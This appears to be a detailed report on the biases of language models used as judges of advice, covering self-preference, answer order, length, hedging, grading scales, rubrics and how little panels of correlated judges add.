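Hiding the author's name is easy and removes the label effect that Chae and colleagues found. The developer should leave the author out altogether, since the label "another language model" also changed the scores. Some pipelines reveal the author by design, for example when a model reviews its own draft in the same conversation, and the developer would need to start a new session for the review. But hiding the name isn't enough on its own, because the judges in Awuni and colleagues' experiment favoured related models without being told who had written what.

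Rewriting the answers in a common style reduced the measured bias in Chen and colleagues' tests but didn't eliminate it. Rewriting is also risky with advice, because its wisdom can depend heavily on the wording. If the rewriter turns "I don't know how firm 'cannot relocate' is" into "Check whether your partner can relocate", the answer reads more smoothly but loses its admission of ignorance. Chen and colleagues checked that meaning survived by comparing numerical representations of the texts before and after rewriting, which could easily miss such a change. A developer should at least have people check that the rewritten answers keep the original uncertainty and main recommendation. The rewriting model may also leave its own style on every answer.

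A developer can deal with same-family preference more directly by dropping any judge that shares a family with either adviser in a comparison. Awuni and colleagues found that 18.5% of pairwise outcomes changed when they replaced a panel balanced across families with a panel that had one judge related to an adviser. Pombal and colleagues found that panels of judges from different families reduced self-preference but did not remove it.

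A judge can also favour a model it isn't related to. On HealthBench, the small Qwen 3 4B judge gave Meta's Llama 4 Maverick about 7 extra points, more than GPT-5 gave itself. Preference leakage can also occur between models with different family names. Before choosing a judge, a developer should therefore find out which models generated the adviser's training data and treat those models as related to the adviser. This is hardest when someone else built the adviser, because they may not disclose the sources.

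If a developer has human scores for a sample of advice, Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest estimating how much the judge overscores models in its own family and subtracting that amount. If the judge scores these models' advice 0.3 points higher than the human scores predict, the developer subtracts 0.3 points from the judge's scores for any new advice they give. The correction carries over the human raters' mistakes, and it is reliable only for advice similar to the sample, so a figure estimated on career questions may be wrong for a dilemma about a dying parent.

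## Do answer order, length and expressed uncertainty change the verdict?

A judge that is unrelated to both advisers and doesn't know who wrote which answer can still be influenced by how the answers are presented. Position bias is a change of verdict caused by the order of the answers. For example, the judge might prefer whichever answer the prompt shows first.

### The swap test

The usual check is to show every pair twice, once in each order. Suppose a developer wants to know whether adviser X gives wiser advice than adviser Y on 100 dilemmas, and the judge gives these (invented) verdicts:

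| Verdicts across the two orders | Pairs |
|---|---|
| X wins both times | 46 |
| Y wins both times | 30 |
| Whichever answer comes first wins both times | 18 |
| Whichever answer comes second wins both times | 6 |

The verdict holds for 76 pairs and flips for 24. X would have won 46 + 18 = 64 comparisons if the developer had always shown it first, and 46 + 6 = 52 if Y had always come first. The developer would probably declare X the winner after seeing only the first result but call it a draw after seeing only the second.

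In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) suggested counting an answer as the winner only if the judge prefers it in both orders, and treating a flip as a tie. With half a point per tie, X gets 46 + 12 = 58 and Y gets 42. X's score is also the average of its results in the two orders, 64 and 52. X's lead is weaker evidence than it may look, because the judge picked the same winner in both orders for only 76 pairs. If the judge had no preference between X and Y, a split at least as uneven as 46 to 30 would still occur about 9% of the time.

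The flip rate and the position bias measure different things. Here the flip rate is 24%, but the answer shown first wins 112 of the 200 verdicts, or 56%, so the bias is 6 percentage points above an even split. If 12 flips had favoured each position, the judge would be just as inconsistent, with a flip rate of 24%, but it would have no position bias.

When swapping the order of two answers flips the verdict, the flip also doesn't show which verdict was right. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) points out that the judge has then picked each answer once, so if one answer is correct, the judge is right in exactly one of the two orders. A verdict that holds in both orders can also be wrong, since a judge that always picks the longer answer would pass every swap test.

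### Position bias in recent judges

Zheng and colleagues tested whether early judges gave the same verdict when the order of two answers was swapped. They made the test hard by using pairs of very similar answers, which GPT-3.5 produced by answering each of 80 questions twice. GPT-4 was consistent 65% of the time, GPT-3.5 46% and Claude-v1 24%. Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in 75% of cases, partly because of the label "Assistant A". When the researchers renamed the assistants, Claude-v1's consistency rose to 56% and it tended to favour the second answer instead.

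Newer judges vary a lot in how much answer order affects them. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on general questions from the same benchmark, MT-Bench, and measured how far each position's share of wins was from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B. The median flip rate was 9% among the 16 judges for which they measured it. This isn't comparable with GPT-4's 35% in 2023, because Zheng and colleagues deliberately built pairs that were hard to tell apart.

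Repeating the same prompt doesn't reveal position bias, because a judge that always picks the first answer gives the same verdict every time. Qwen 3 8B had the largest position bias of the 21 judges, yet its verdicts were almost identical when Norman and colleagues reran the same comparisons (a reliability of 0.992).

The direction of the bias can also change with the task. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a small test, GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, the same model's verdict depended on the order in 329 comparisons, and in 273 of those it picked whichever answer came second. Claude Haiku 4.5 did the same in 794 of its 908 order-dependent comparisons, although Norman and colleagues found a bias of only 4.1 points for it on general questions. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge's published position bias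 applies to advice.

### Does the bias grow when answers are close?

It generally does. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites work by Shi and colleagues that found position bias to be strongest when the answers differ little in quality. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* provides a larger comparison. Its easy set contains answers from six models of very different ability, and its hard set contains six answers to each question from a single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Thirteen judges compared every pair in both orders. These are the shares of pairs on which some of the judges were inconsistent:

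| Judge | Answers from six different models | Answers from one model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 16.0% | 46.0% |
| Graduate students | 14.5% | 33.2% |

Inconsistency roughly tripled across the 13 judges. Position bias doesn't account for all of this inconsistency, because the models' output also varied at random and the measure counts a tie in one order and a win in the other as inconsistent. The human figures come from only 50 questions, and they include disagreement between people because different students judged the two orders. Even so, GPT-5-Chat was less consistent with itself on the close pairs than the students were with each other.

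The verdicts that stay the same when the answers swap places seem fairly coherent. The study also calculated how many of the 30 verdicts on each question would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking of the six answers. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard set, the average was 4.1. Inconsistent pairs account for at least 3.75 of these changes, since 25% of the 15 pairs were inconsistent and each needs at least one change. Among the remaining pairs, the judge rarely preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

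Harder comparisons don't always make a judge less stable. Norman and colleagues also used JudgeBench, a harder collection in which one answer is objectively correct. The median flip rate rose to 17%, but the rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to about 60% of their earlier levels. A capable judge can work out which answer is correct and choose it in either order. Two good pieces of advice about the job abroad offer no objectively correct answer to find, so the close pairs written by a single model are probably a better guide to how often a judge's verdicts on advice would flip.

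Scoring each answer separately avoids the effect of answer order, but the order of criteria in the rubric can still matter. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared rankings based on a fixed order of criteria with rankings based on a balanced set of orders. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, the judge with the least bias on average, the top-ranked answer changed for 21% to 38% of prompts. So if a rubric for advice always lists "clear next steps" before "intellectual humility", that order could affect which answer ranks first. The study found that shuffling the order at random was enough if the aim was only to improve the correlation with human scores.

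### Length and thoroughness

Verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers than their content warrants. The cleanest test is to add words without adding content. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the numbered lists in 23 answers, then put each rephrased list in front of the original, so that five points became ten items with every point made twice. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 preferred it in two.

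Length bias is hard to isolate because longer advice usually contains more information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* divides the reasons an answer wins a comparison into desirability, which covers qualities such as correctness and consistency and doesn't depend on length, and information mass, the amount of information in the answer, which does depend on length. Its experiments suggest that length affects verdicts through information mass. If so, a judge that prefers the longer answer may be responding to the extra information, which may or may not make the advice wiser.

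Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, proposed a statistical correction. AlpacaEval is an automatic test in which a judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The correction, which *RainbowPO* (2024) describes in plain terms, predicts the judge's preference from the model, the instruction and the difference in length. In simplified form:

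probability that the model's answer wins = σ(a + d + φL)

Here, a is the model's general strength relative to the baseline, d adjusts for the particular instruction, L is how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, and φ is how strongly length affects the verdict. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. After fitting the equation to the judge's verdicts, the researcher sets L to zero and averages the predictions over all instructions. This average estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

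For example, suppose a is 0.2, d is 0, φ is 0.5 per hundred words, and an adviser writes 200 words more than the baseline. Its predicted win rate is σ(0.2 + 0.5 × 2) = σ(1.2), or about 77%. At the baseline length, where L is zero, the predicted rate is σ(0.2), or about 55%, so most of the adviser's apparent lead came from length or from something that accompanies length.

Correcting for answer length raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous chatbots, from 0.94 to 0.98. This is good evidence that the correction brings the ranking closer to people's preferences on general requests, but it isn't evidence that the same correction would help rank advisers by wisdom.

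### A short wise reply against a long list

Suppose an adviser model answers the person with the job offer in two sentences:

> Before you reply to the employer, ask your partner whether "cannot relocate" means this year or ever. If it means this year, ask for a later start date. If it means ever, you are also deciding about the relationship, and your partner should be part of that decision.

Another adviser lists twenty considerations in 300 words, including salary, tax, visas, housing, health insurance and, at number fourteen, the partner's feelings. A judge that scores replies by coverage will rate the list higher. The short reply is wiser on most accounts of wisdom because it identifies the question that the others depend on, but it earns no credit for leaving the rest out when the score is a count of considerations.

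A correction for length would help the short reply here, but it is crude because it helps every short answer. It would help "Follow your heart" even more, because that answer is shorter.

The correction would remove real merit if the qualities that make advice wiser also make it longer. A third adviser might add another hundred words on what the partner would lose by moving, and on how the choice changes if the partner is caring for a dying parent. Those words show interest balancing and context sensitivity. If advice with these skills is generally longer, the equation will attribute part of its advantage to φ, and setting L to zero will remove that part. This happens because the regression uses only the length of the answers, so it can't distinguish useful detail from padding.

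Length correction can also fail when an adviser never varies the length of its answers. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes that the method needs some long and some short answers from every model, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for them. If an adviser always replies in two sentences, the verdicts on its answers can't show how it would do at 300 words, so the corrected figure is a guess. The paper suggests prompting such a model for longer and shorter answers.

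For advice, editing the replies is probably more informative than running a regression. A developer can write two longer versions of the two-sentence reply, one padded with restatements and one that adds a relevant point about the partner. If the padding raises the score, the judge has a verbosity bias. If only the relevant point raises it, the judge is responding to content, although it may still give too much credit for coverage.

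Recent judges seem to be less affected by length, but the evidence is mixed. Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was about 0.01 or less for all 21 judges. They warn that they used a single pairwise prompt and do not claim that the bias has gone. A raw correlation is also a weak test because it doesn't hold quality constant. If the longer answers were better on average, an unbiased judge would prefer them somewhat more often, so a correlation of zero could reflect a bias against length.

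Direct tests with padding are less reassuring. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had a model pad the worse answer in pairs where the better one could be verified. Without explicit reasoning, Qwen 3 4B was consistent in 88% of reasoning questions but only 59% of difficult chat questions, which are closer to advice. The larger Qwen 3 8B had a length correlation of only 0.001 in Norman and colleagues' study. The two results don't contradict each other, since the models and tasks differ, but a tiny correlation doesn't prove that a judge resists padding.

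### How judges treat expressions of uncertainty

Intellectual humility often appears in advice as a hedge, such as "I don't know how firm 'cannot relocate' is". A judge that penalises all hedging will mark down such advice, which a wisdom rating should reward, but one that rewards all hedging will favour empty caution, such as "Every situation is different, and only you can know what is right."

There is good evidence that older judges penalize answers for expressing uncertainty. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, took answers to factual questions and added phrases expressing doubt or confidence without changing the facts. The judges had a reference answer and only had to decide whether each answer was correct. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers when they were plain, 91.2% when they sounded confident and 73.7% when they sounded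 unsure. For Llama 3 8B, the share fell from 95.0% for plain answers to 47.8% for unsure ones.

The same change hardly affected people's verdicts. Nine annotators, three for each version, judged 100 of the items and were right 87.3% of the time on plain answers and 87.0% on those that expressed uncertainty. They had the reference answer too, which makes it easy to ignore tone. People choosing between two pieces of advice have no such reference and may react more to tone.

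The researchers also tested pairs in which only one answer followed the instruction correctly. These are the rates at which the judges picked the correct answer, averaged over both orders:

| Judge | Both answers plain | Correct answer unsure, wrong answer plain | Correct answer unsure, wrong answer confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0% | 46.8% | 52.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 88.5% | 72.0% | 75.8% |
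| GPT-4-turbo | 92.9% | 86.3% | 88.8% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 88.3% | 90.3% |

All four judges were more likely to pick a wrong answer when it was stated plainly than when it expressed confidence, so they seem to penalize any comment on certainty, and doubt most of all. For advice, this suggests that judges could favor "Take the job" over both "I'm certain you should take the job" and "I'm not sure, but I would take the job".

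The penalty for expressing doubt was large enough to reverse a ranking. When Llama 3 70B compared answers from GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, it preferred GPT-4o's 58.6% of the time. With expressions of doubt added to GPT-4o's answers, this fell to 22.8%.

The evidence that judges reward hedging is much weaker, and suggests at most that one judge was mildly lenient in one setting. GPT-4-turbo accepted a slightly larger share of GPT-4's correct answers when they expressed uncertainty (88.5%) than when they were plain (86.5%). It also accepted a larger share of wrong answers when they expressed uncertainty (11.5%, against 8.3%). But it didn't show the same leniency towards correct answers by another model, Microsoft's New Bing, and it penalised expressed uncertainty in the pairwise comparisons.

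These judges date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the penalty may not apply to current ones. In Litvak and Liu's study, GPT-5.2 gave lower usefulness ratings when an adviser raised more missing facts. That result points in a similar direction but doesn't isolate the effect of hedging.

Applying the findings to advice also requires care, because Lee and colleagues' phrases carried no information about the question. "I'm not sure, but" adds nothing to the statement that 53 is the first prime after 50, so a judge's slight preference for the plain version is reasonable. But a user can learn what to find out from advice that expresses doubt about how long the partner must stay in the city. A judge that penalises the uninformative phrase might still reward this kind of doubt.

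A developer can test for this by writing three versions of answer B that differ only in the opening. One names the uncertainty about the partner, one has no opening, and one opens with "Every situation is different." These invented scores show how three kinds of judge might respond:

| Opening of the answer | Judge that recognises humility | Judge that penalises hedging | Judge that rewards caution |
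|---|---|---|---|
| Names the missing fact | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| None | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| "Every situation is different" | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The generic opening separates a judge that recognises humility from one that rewards caution. The two would look equally good if the test compared only the specific opening with no opening. The generic opening is particularly important when the rubric names intellectual humility, because the judge might then give credit for any phrase that sounds humble.

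### The choice of grading scale

The numbers on the scale can also affect how well a judge matches people. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students and six judge models score 150 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The researchers compared the average human score with the average model score for each item, using an intraclass correlation that measures absolute agreement:

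| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six benchmarks | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| MoralChoice (moral judgments) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| MT-Bench (open-ended answers) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The 0–5 scale did best overall, but only slightly better than 0–100. Advice on a personal dilemma resembles the items in both MoralChoice and MT-Bench, but a different scale did better on each. With only 25 items per benchmark, either difference could be due to chance. The type of item mattered more than the scale, since agreement was far lower on open-ended answers whichever scale the raters used.

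Scores on different scales also aren't interchangeable. A judge that gives an answer 4 out of 5 may not give it about 8 out of 10. The researchers rescaled each model's scores to a common range and measured how well that model's scores agreed across the three scales. Agreement averaged 0.958 on MoralChoice but 0.740 on MT-Bench, where Mistral 7B reached only 0.479. A developer who scores this year's adviser from 0 to 5 and next year's from 0 to 10 could therefore see a change caused by the scale.

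The raters in this study could use fractions on every scale, but many developers ask for whole numbers. That leaves six possible scores on a 0–5 scale and makes similar advisers harder to tell apart.

### Do reasoning and rubrics help?

Some models can write out intermediate reasoning before they give a verdict. Jayarao and colleagues turned this feature on and off in small Qwen 3 models and compared it with other aids. These are the accuracies of the 4B model, where guessing would give 50%:

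| Aid given to the judge | Difficult chat questions | Safety questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1% | 84.2% |
| Rubric | 68.9% | 95.3% |
| Seven solved examples | 69.4% | 91.7% |
| Explicit reasoning | 78.8% | 87.7% |

Reasoning also raised the judge's consistency from 83.4% to 91.3% when the answers swapped places, and from 73.9% to 83.5% when the worse answer was padded. A verdict with reasoning took about 1.8 times the computation of one without, so running both orders with reasoning would take about 3.6 times the computation of a single verdict without reasoning.

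Larger models may gain less from reasoning. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, raising the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b from low to high made its verdicts only slightly more consistent. Norman and colleagues switched reasoning off where they could, including for GPT-5.4, so the 8.3-point bias they found in that model may be smaller in normal use.

Rubrics did better than reasoning only on safety questions. Jayarao and colleagues think this is because safety judgments follow a policy that a rubric can spell out. Their safety rubrics define a correct refusal and penalise hedging, among other faults. Penalising hedging may be sensible for refusals, but a developer who reused that criterion for advice could mark down answer B for expressing uncertainty. The study measured the effects of order and padding with and without reasoning but not with rubrics, so it doesn't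 show whether rubrics reduce them.

Using the same rubric for every comparison can reduce the effect of answer order. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* had judges write one rubric for each question and apply it to every pair of answers. This reduced inconsistency by 16.1%, which would bring a rate of 40% down to about 34%. The researchers think this works because judges otherwise change their criteria from one pair to the next. For example, a judge might value decisiveness when comparing answers A and B, but humility when comparing B with a list of twenty considerations.

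If the judge writes the rubric, however, the rubric will contain the judge's own standard for good advice. The judge could write a rubric that always requires a firm recommendation, then choose answer A in both orders. A developer can catch this by having people read the rubric before the judge uses it, which takes far less time than having them rate every answer.

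## Can a model recognise advice better than its own, and do panels help?

A judge model applies its own standard of good advice, so it may fail to recognise better advice from an adviser wiser than itself. Anyone who uses a model to judge a stronger adviser is hoping that judging advice is easier than giving it.

For some tasks, checking an answer is clearly easier than producing one. A student can check a proof line by line that they could never have found, and a programmer can run tests on code they couldn't have written. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) note in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that oversight by models has shown promise on such tasks. Advice about whether to take a job abroad has no agreed test. A judge can check what the answer says about visas, but it can't verify step by step that the person should go.

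Recognising good advice could still be somewhat easier than giving it. A friend might never think to ask whether "cannot relocate" means this year or ever, yet see at once that the question matters when someone else asks it. But a friend convinced that such chances come only once might see the same question as dithering, and a judge model could make the same mistake. The closest evidence on how often this happens comes from questions with right answers.

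### When the judge could not have answered the question

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested whether judges can grade answers to questions they get wrong themselves. They collected 1,200 answers from six models to 200 questions. Of these questions, 160 were new ones about business and finance, and the rest were about mathematics and reasoning. Three analysts with degrees in finance marked each answer as correct or incorrect. Five of the models then acted as judges. In the pairwise test, the judge compared a correct answer with an incorrect one, in both orders.

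The researchers also varied the reference answer in the judge's prompt. These are the kappas between the two strongest judges and the human verdicts:

| Reference in the prompt | GPT-4o, questions it answered correctly | GPT-4o, questions it missed | Llama 3.3 70B, questions it answered correctly | Llama 3.3 70B, questions it missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| The judge's own answer | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
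| An answer written by a person | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.80 |

Questions that a judge misses are probably also harder to grade, which might explain some of the gap in the top row. Difficulty can't explain most of the gap, because both judges reached 0.80 on the missed questions once they had a human reference, which shows that they could do the comparison but didn't know the answer. With a human reference, even the small Qwen 2.5 7B graded single answers better (0.63) than GPT-4o did with its own answers as references (0.52).

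An overall agreement figure can hide this weakness because it combines questions the judge can answer with questions it can't. When the adviser is better than the judge, much of its advantage comes from questions that only the adviser gets right, which are the ones the judge grades least accurately.

Krumdick and colleagues left out open-ended requests, such as one for a travel blog, because they have many acceptable answers, so their results apply to advice only by analogy. A judge that wouldn't have thought of the partner's interests may be in the same position as GPT-4o judging answers to a question it got wrong. Or it may do better, because a good answer about the job explains why the partner matters, and the judge can follow the explanation.

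### A reference answer for a life dilemma

A correct reference helps a judge a lot with a finance question because every correct answer has to match it. If a developer asked an experienced counsellor to write a reference for each dilemma, it might help less, because good advice can differ. One counsellor might suggest a year of living apart, and another might suggest asking for a later start date. A judge given only the first reply as a reference could mark down the second for being different.

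Krumdick and colleagues tested the effect of misleading references by editing human references to reach a wrong answer while keeping their style. On the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judge's agreement with people was 0.21 with these references, compared with 0.46 with no reference and 0.50 with a reference from an unrelated question. When models judge advice, using one counsellor's reply as the reference could similarly mislead them about every other defensible reply.

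A developer could instead give the judge several good replies that reach different recommendations, and tell it that an answer need not match any of them. Other options are a list of things a good adviser should find out, like the lists of missing facts that Litvak and Liu gave their judge, or a list of mistakes, such as treating a guess about the partner's motives as a fact. Each option gives the judge some information it may lack, but none specifies how to weigh the partner's career against the user's.

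People may not need to write this material from scratch. References that GPT-4o wrote and people verified worked about as well as human-written ones (0.61 against 0.69, a difference that was not statistically significant). The verification is essential, because 15 of the 40 original references that GPT-4 wrote for the mathematics and reasoning questions were wrong or inconsistent, including one that gave a triangle an area of zero. A counsellor who reviews a model's list of considerations has a harder job, because a missing consideration is less obvious than a wrong number.

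### Do more capable models make the same mistakes?

A panel might help because one judge can see the point of advice that another misses. This depends on the judges making different mistakes. If their errors are correlated, meaning that several judges make mistakes on the same items, their agreement adds little evidence.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs drawn from 71 models did so about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, answered by 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

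They also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs, which is closer to judging advice because it has no answer key. The models' errors, measured against human ratings, had a correlation of about 0.65 for two typical models from different companies. This is probably an overestimate, because if the human rater was too harsh on a résumé, every model that rated it fairly would appear to have made the same error.

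Goel and colleagues use a measure that adjusts for accuracy, because two good models will often agree by both being right. Their measure, CAPA, has the same form as kappa, but it defines chance agreement as the agreement expected from two models with the same accuracies and unrelated mistakes. If two such models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, they would both be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of questions and pick the same wrong option on 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3, or about 1.3%, so chance agreement is about 65.3%. If the models being compared actually agree on 79% of questions, their similarity is (0.79 − 0.653) / 0.347, or about 0.39. The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to each option, so two models that split their probability almost evenly between the same options don't count as opposites when their top choices differ.

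Judges also give higher scores to models more similar to themselves. Goel and colleagues had nine judges decide, without an answer key, whether 39 models had answered hard exam questions correctly. All nine showed this pattern, even after the researchers controlled for the models' actual accuracy (correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). Shared mistakes could explain this without any preference for a familiar style, since a judge that makes the same mistake as another model will mark it as correct.

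Kim and colleagues show how this affects rankings. When they used one model's answers as the key for marking other models, it overrated weaker models and underrated stronger ones, because it counted shared mistakes as correct and gave no credit for correct answers it had missed. This test is harsher than ordinary judging, where the judge can revise its answer after reading a better one. But it shows that when the judge doesn't revise its answer, a wiser adviser gets no credit for its better advice.

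On multiple-choice tests, more capable models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both collections of questions. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in all three datasets, after allowing for shared developers. How much accuracy matters is less clear. In their set of 71 models, agreement on wrong answers was about 5 percentage points higher for each standard deviation of a model's accuracy, compared with about 2 points for models from the same company. In the larger set, sharing a company or an architecture mattered more than accuracy did.

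Errors in the answer key could explain part of the trend. As models improve, a larger share of their remaining "mistakes" will be on questions where the key is wrong, and good models will agree on those. Goel and colleagues found that models' answers were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty alone is a poor explanation for the trend. Both studies used models from early 2025 or before, and neither included advice. Still, they are a good reason not to assume that leading judges from three different companies have different blind spots.

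### What a panel of nine judges is worth

Statisticians have a simple formula for the effective number of judges on a panel. Suppose that each judge's errors have variance σ² and that any two judges' errors have a correlation of r. The error of the average of n judges then has variance

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m judges with unrelated errors has variance σ² / m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that would be just as precise:

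effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Nine judges with an error correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.6) = 9 / 5.8, or about 1.6 independent judges. Adding more judges hardly helps, because at this correlation the effective number can never exceed 1 / 0.6, or about 1.67.

| Judges on the panel | Effective number if r = 0 | If r = 0.3 | If r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
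| 9 | 9 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

Even this can be too optimistic, because the formula covers only errors that vary from answer to answer. Suppose every judge on a panel scores advice from chatbots half a point too high on a 5-point scale, and each judge's score also varies at random with a standard deviation of 1 point. Averaging nine judges reduces the random part to 0.33 points, and averaging 100 reduces it to 0.1, but adding judges does not reduce the half-point error they share.

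The correlation would not reveal this constant bias either. If the judges overrated only firm recommendations, the bias would make their errors correlated, but a developer could detect this only by comparing their scores with trusted ones. The r in the formula is a correlation between errors, and calculating an error requires a standard for the right score. For wisdom, r is therefore unknown. Researchers can measure it only on other tasks, or against human ratings whose validity is in doubt.

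### How mixed panels perform

The largest direct tests of panels use a task very different from judging advice. Each judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Because 100 people have labelled each item, researchers can compare the panel's answers with the majority answer from a large group.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave 1,000 such items to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, making the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% in a simulation where the same judges made their errors independently.

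All nine judges gave the same label to 319 items, and 29 of those labels (9%) were wrong. Nine judges of this quality would almost never agree on a wrong answer if their errors were independent. A developer shouldn't treat a verdict as nearly certain just because nine models all prefer the same advice.

The panel was barely better than its best member, which scored 71.8%. On two related sets of items, the panel scored 6.5 and 2.5 points below the best judge. Kohli also tried giving more weight to better judges and estimating each judge's error rates. These methods closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even with access to the correct labels.

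But a developer doesn't usually know which judge is best. The nine judges' average accuracy was about 67.5%, so the panel was 4.5 points better than a judge picked at random. This may explain why earlier work was more positive. As Kohli describes it, a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues found that panels of small, varied models did better than single large judges on six datasets, but it compared the panels with the average judge, not the best. A panel is a reasonable protection against choosing a bad judge, but it is much less useful for detecting something that all its members miss.

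Other panels have given mixed results. *SynthAVE* (2026) tested a panel on labelling products in online shops. The panel beat every individual judge, but its 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth only about 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. Mixing families also reduces the effect of the family preferences described earlier, though it doesn't remove it.

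*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) is less encouraging, and closer to advice because its judges scored answers against rubrics. It took the median score of three or four judges on seven sets of answers. The median was not clearly more accurate than the best single judge on any set, even with more capable models on the panel. The study also examined 83 mistakes that Jev, a separate scoring model, had made with high confidence. The median of three language models repeated 82 of them. Some of these could be errors in the human labels, but the panel agreed with Jev too often to help identify which ones.

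*RoPoLL* (2026) found correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 between judges in a pool of 13, and concluded that a panel of any size is equivalent to at most about 1.4 to 2 independent judges. These correlations appear to be between the judges' scores rather than their errors. Good judges' scores should be correlated because some answers are better than others, so the equivalent number of independent judges may be higher.

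Much larger panels have the same limit. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 models on the same kind of sentence task as Kohli and got 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes. They also tested whether a panel reproduces the range of human opinion, which matters more for advice. If 60% of people choose one label, 30% another and 10% the last, a good panel should split in roughly the same way. The 32 models came about as close to the human split as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would, depending on the set of items. The researchers estimate that an unlimited number of similar models would match the human split only as well as 2.4 to 4.0 people would.

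They also found that the most accurate judges don't make the best panel. Starting with the top five or seven models, they replaced up to two with models ranked between 15th and 32nd. The new panels made more varied errors and were slightly more accurate, by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The strong models they removed had mostly duplicated each other. However, the researchers needed human labels to find these replacements. They also constructed an example in which a more varied panel is further from human opinion, so variety alone doesn't guarantee a better panel.

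A developer who wants a panel to judge advice will probably get most of the benefit from three to five judges from different model families. In Kohli's study, five judges were worth 1.96 independent votes, and the other four added only 0.22. The money for more judges would be better spent on human ratings.

### Two judges agreed where trained coders did not

High agreement between judges can mean that they are accurate or that they are wrong in the same way. A 2026 study of motivational interviewing shows how hard it is to tell which. Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling for people who are unsure about a change, such as drinking less. When the client argues against changing, the counsellor should accept the client's view without arguing, but also keep the possibility of change open.

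*Rolling With Resistance* (Chen, Shen and Tang, 2026) scored models' replies on two scales from 0 to 3. Goal persistence measures whether a reply keeps the client's intended change in view, and relational attunement measures whether it respects the client's position and autonomy. In one case, a client played down drinking five or six beers in an evening. A reply that said this could still be binge drinking, and asked how the client felt about that, scored 3 for persistence. A reply that conceded the point and said the total mattered less scored 2. The skill these scales measure overlaps with wisdom, since an adviser must often weigh a person's goals against their present feelings, but neither scale measures wisdom itself.

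Two judge models from different families agreed on goal persistence at a weighted kappa of 0.728 across 491 replies. Three people with two years of counselling training scored 96 replies, with an average agreement of 0.13. A developer could easily conclude from these figures that models are much better at this than trained people.

The models may simply be more consistent than people, who get tired and interpret words in their own way, because they apply the same instructions every time. The judges' agreement also rose from 0.448 to 0.728 after the researchers improved the instructions by requiring a judge to quote the words that kept the topic of change alive before giving a 2 or more. The two figures come from different sets of replies.

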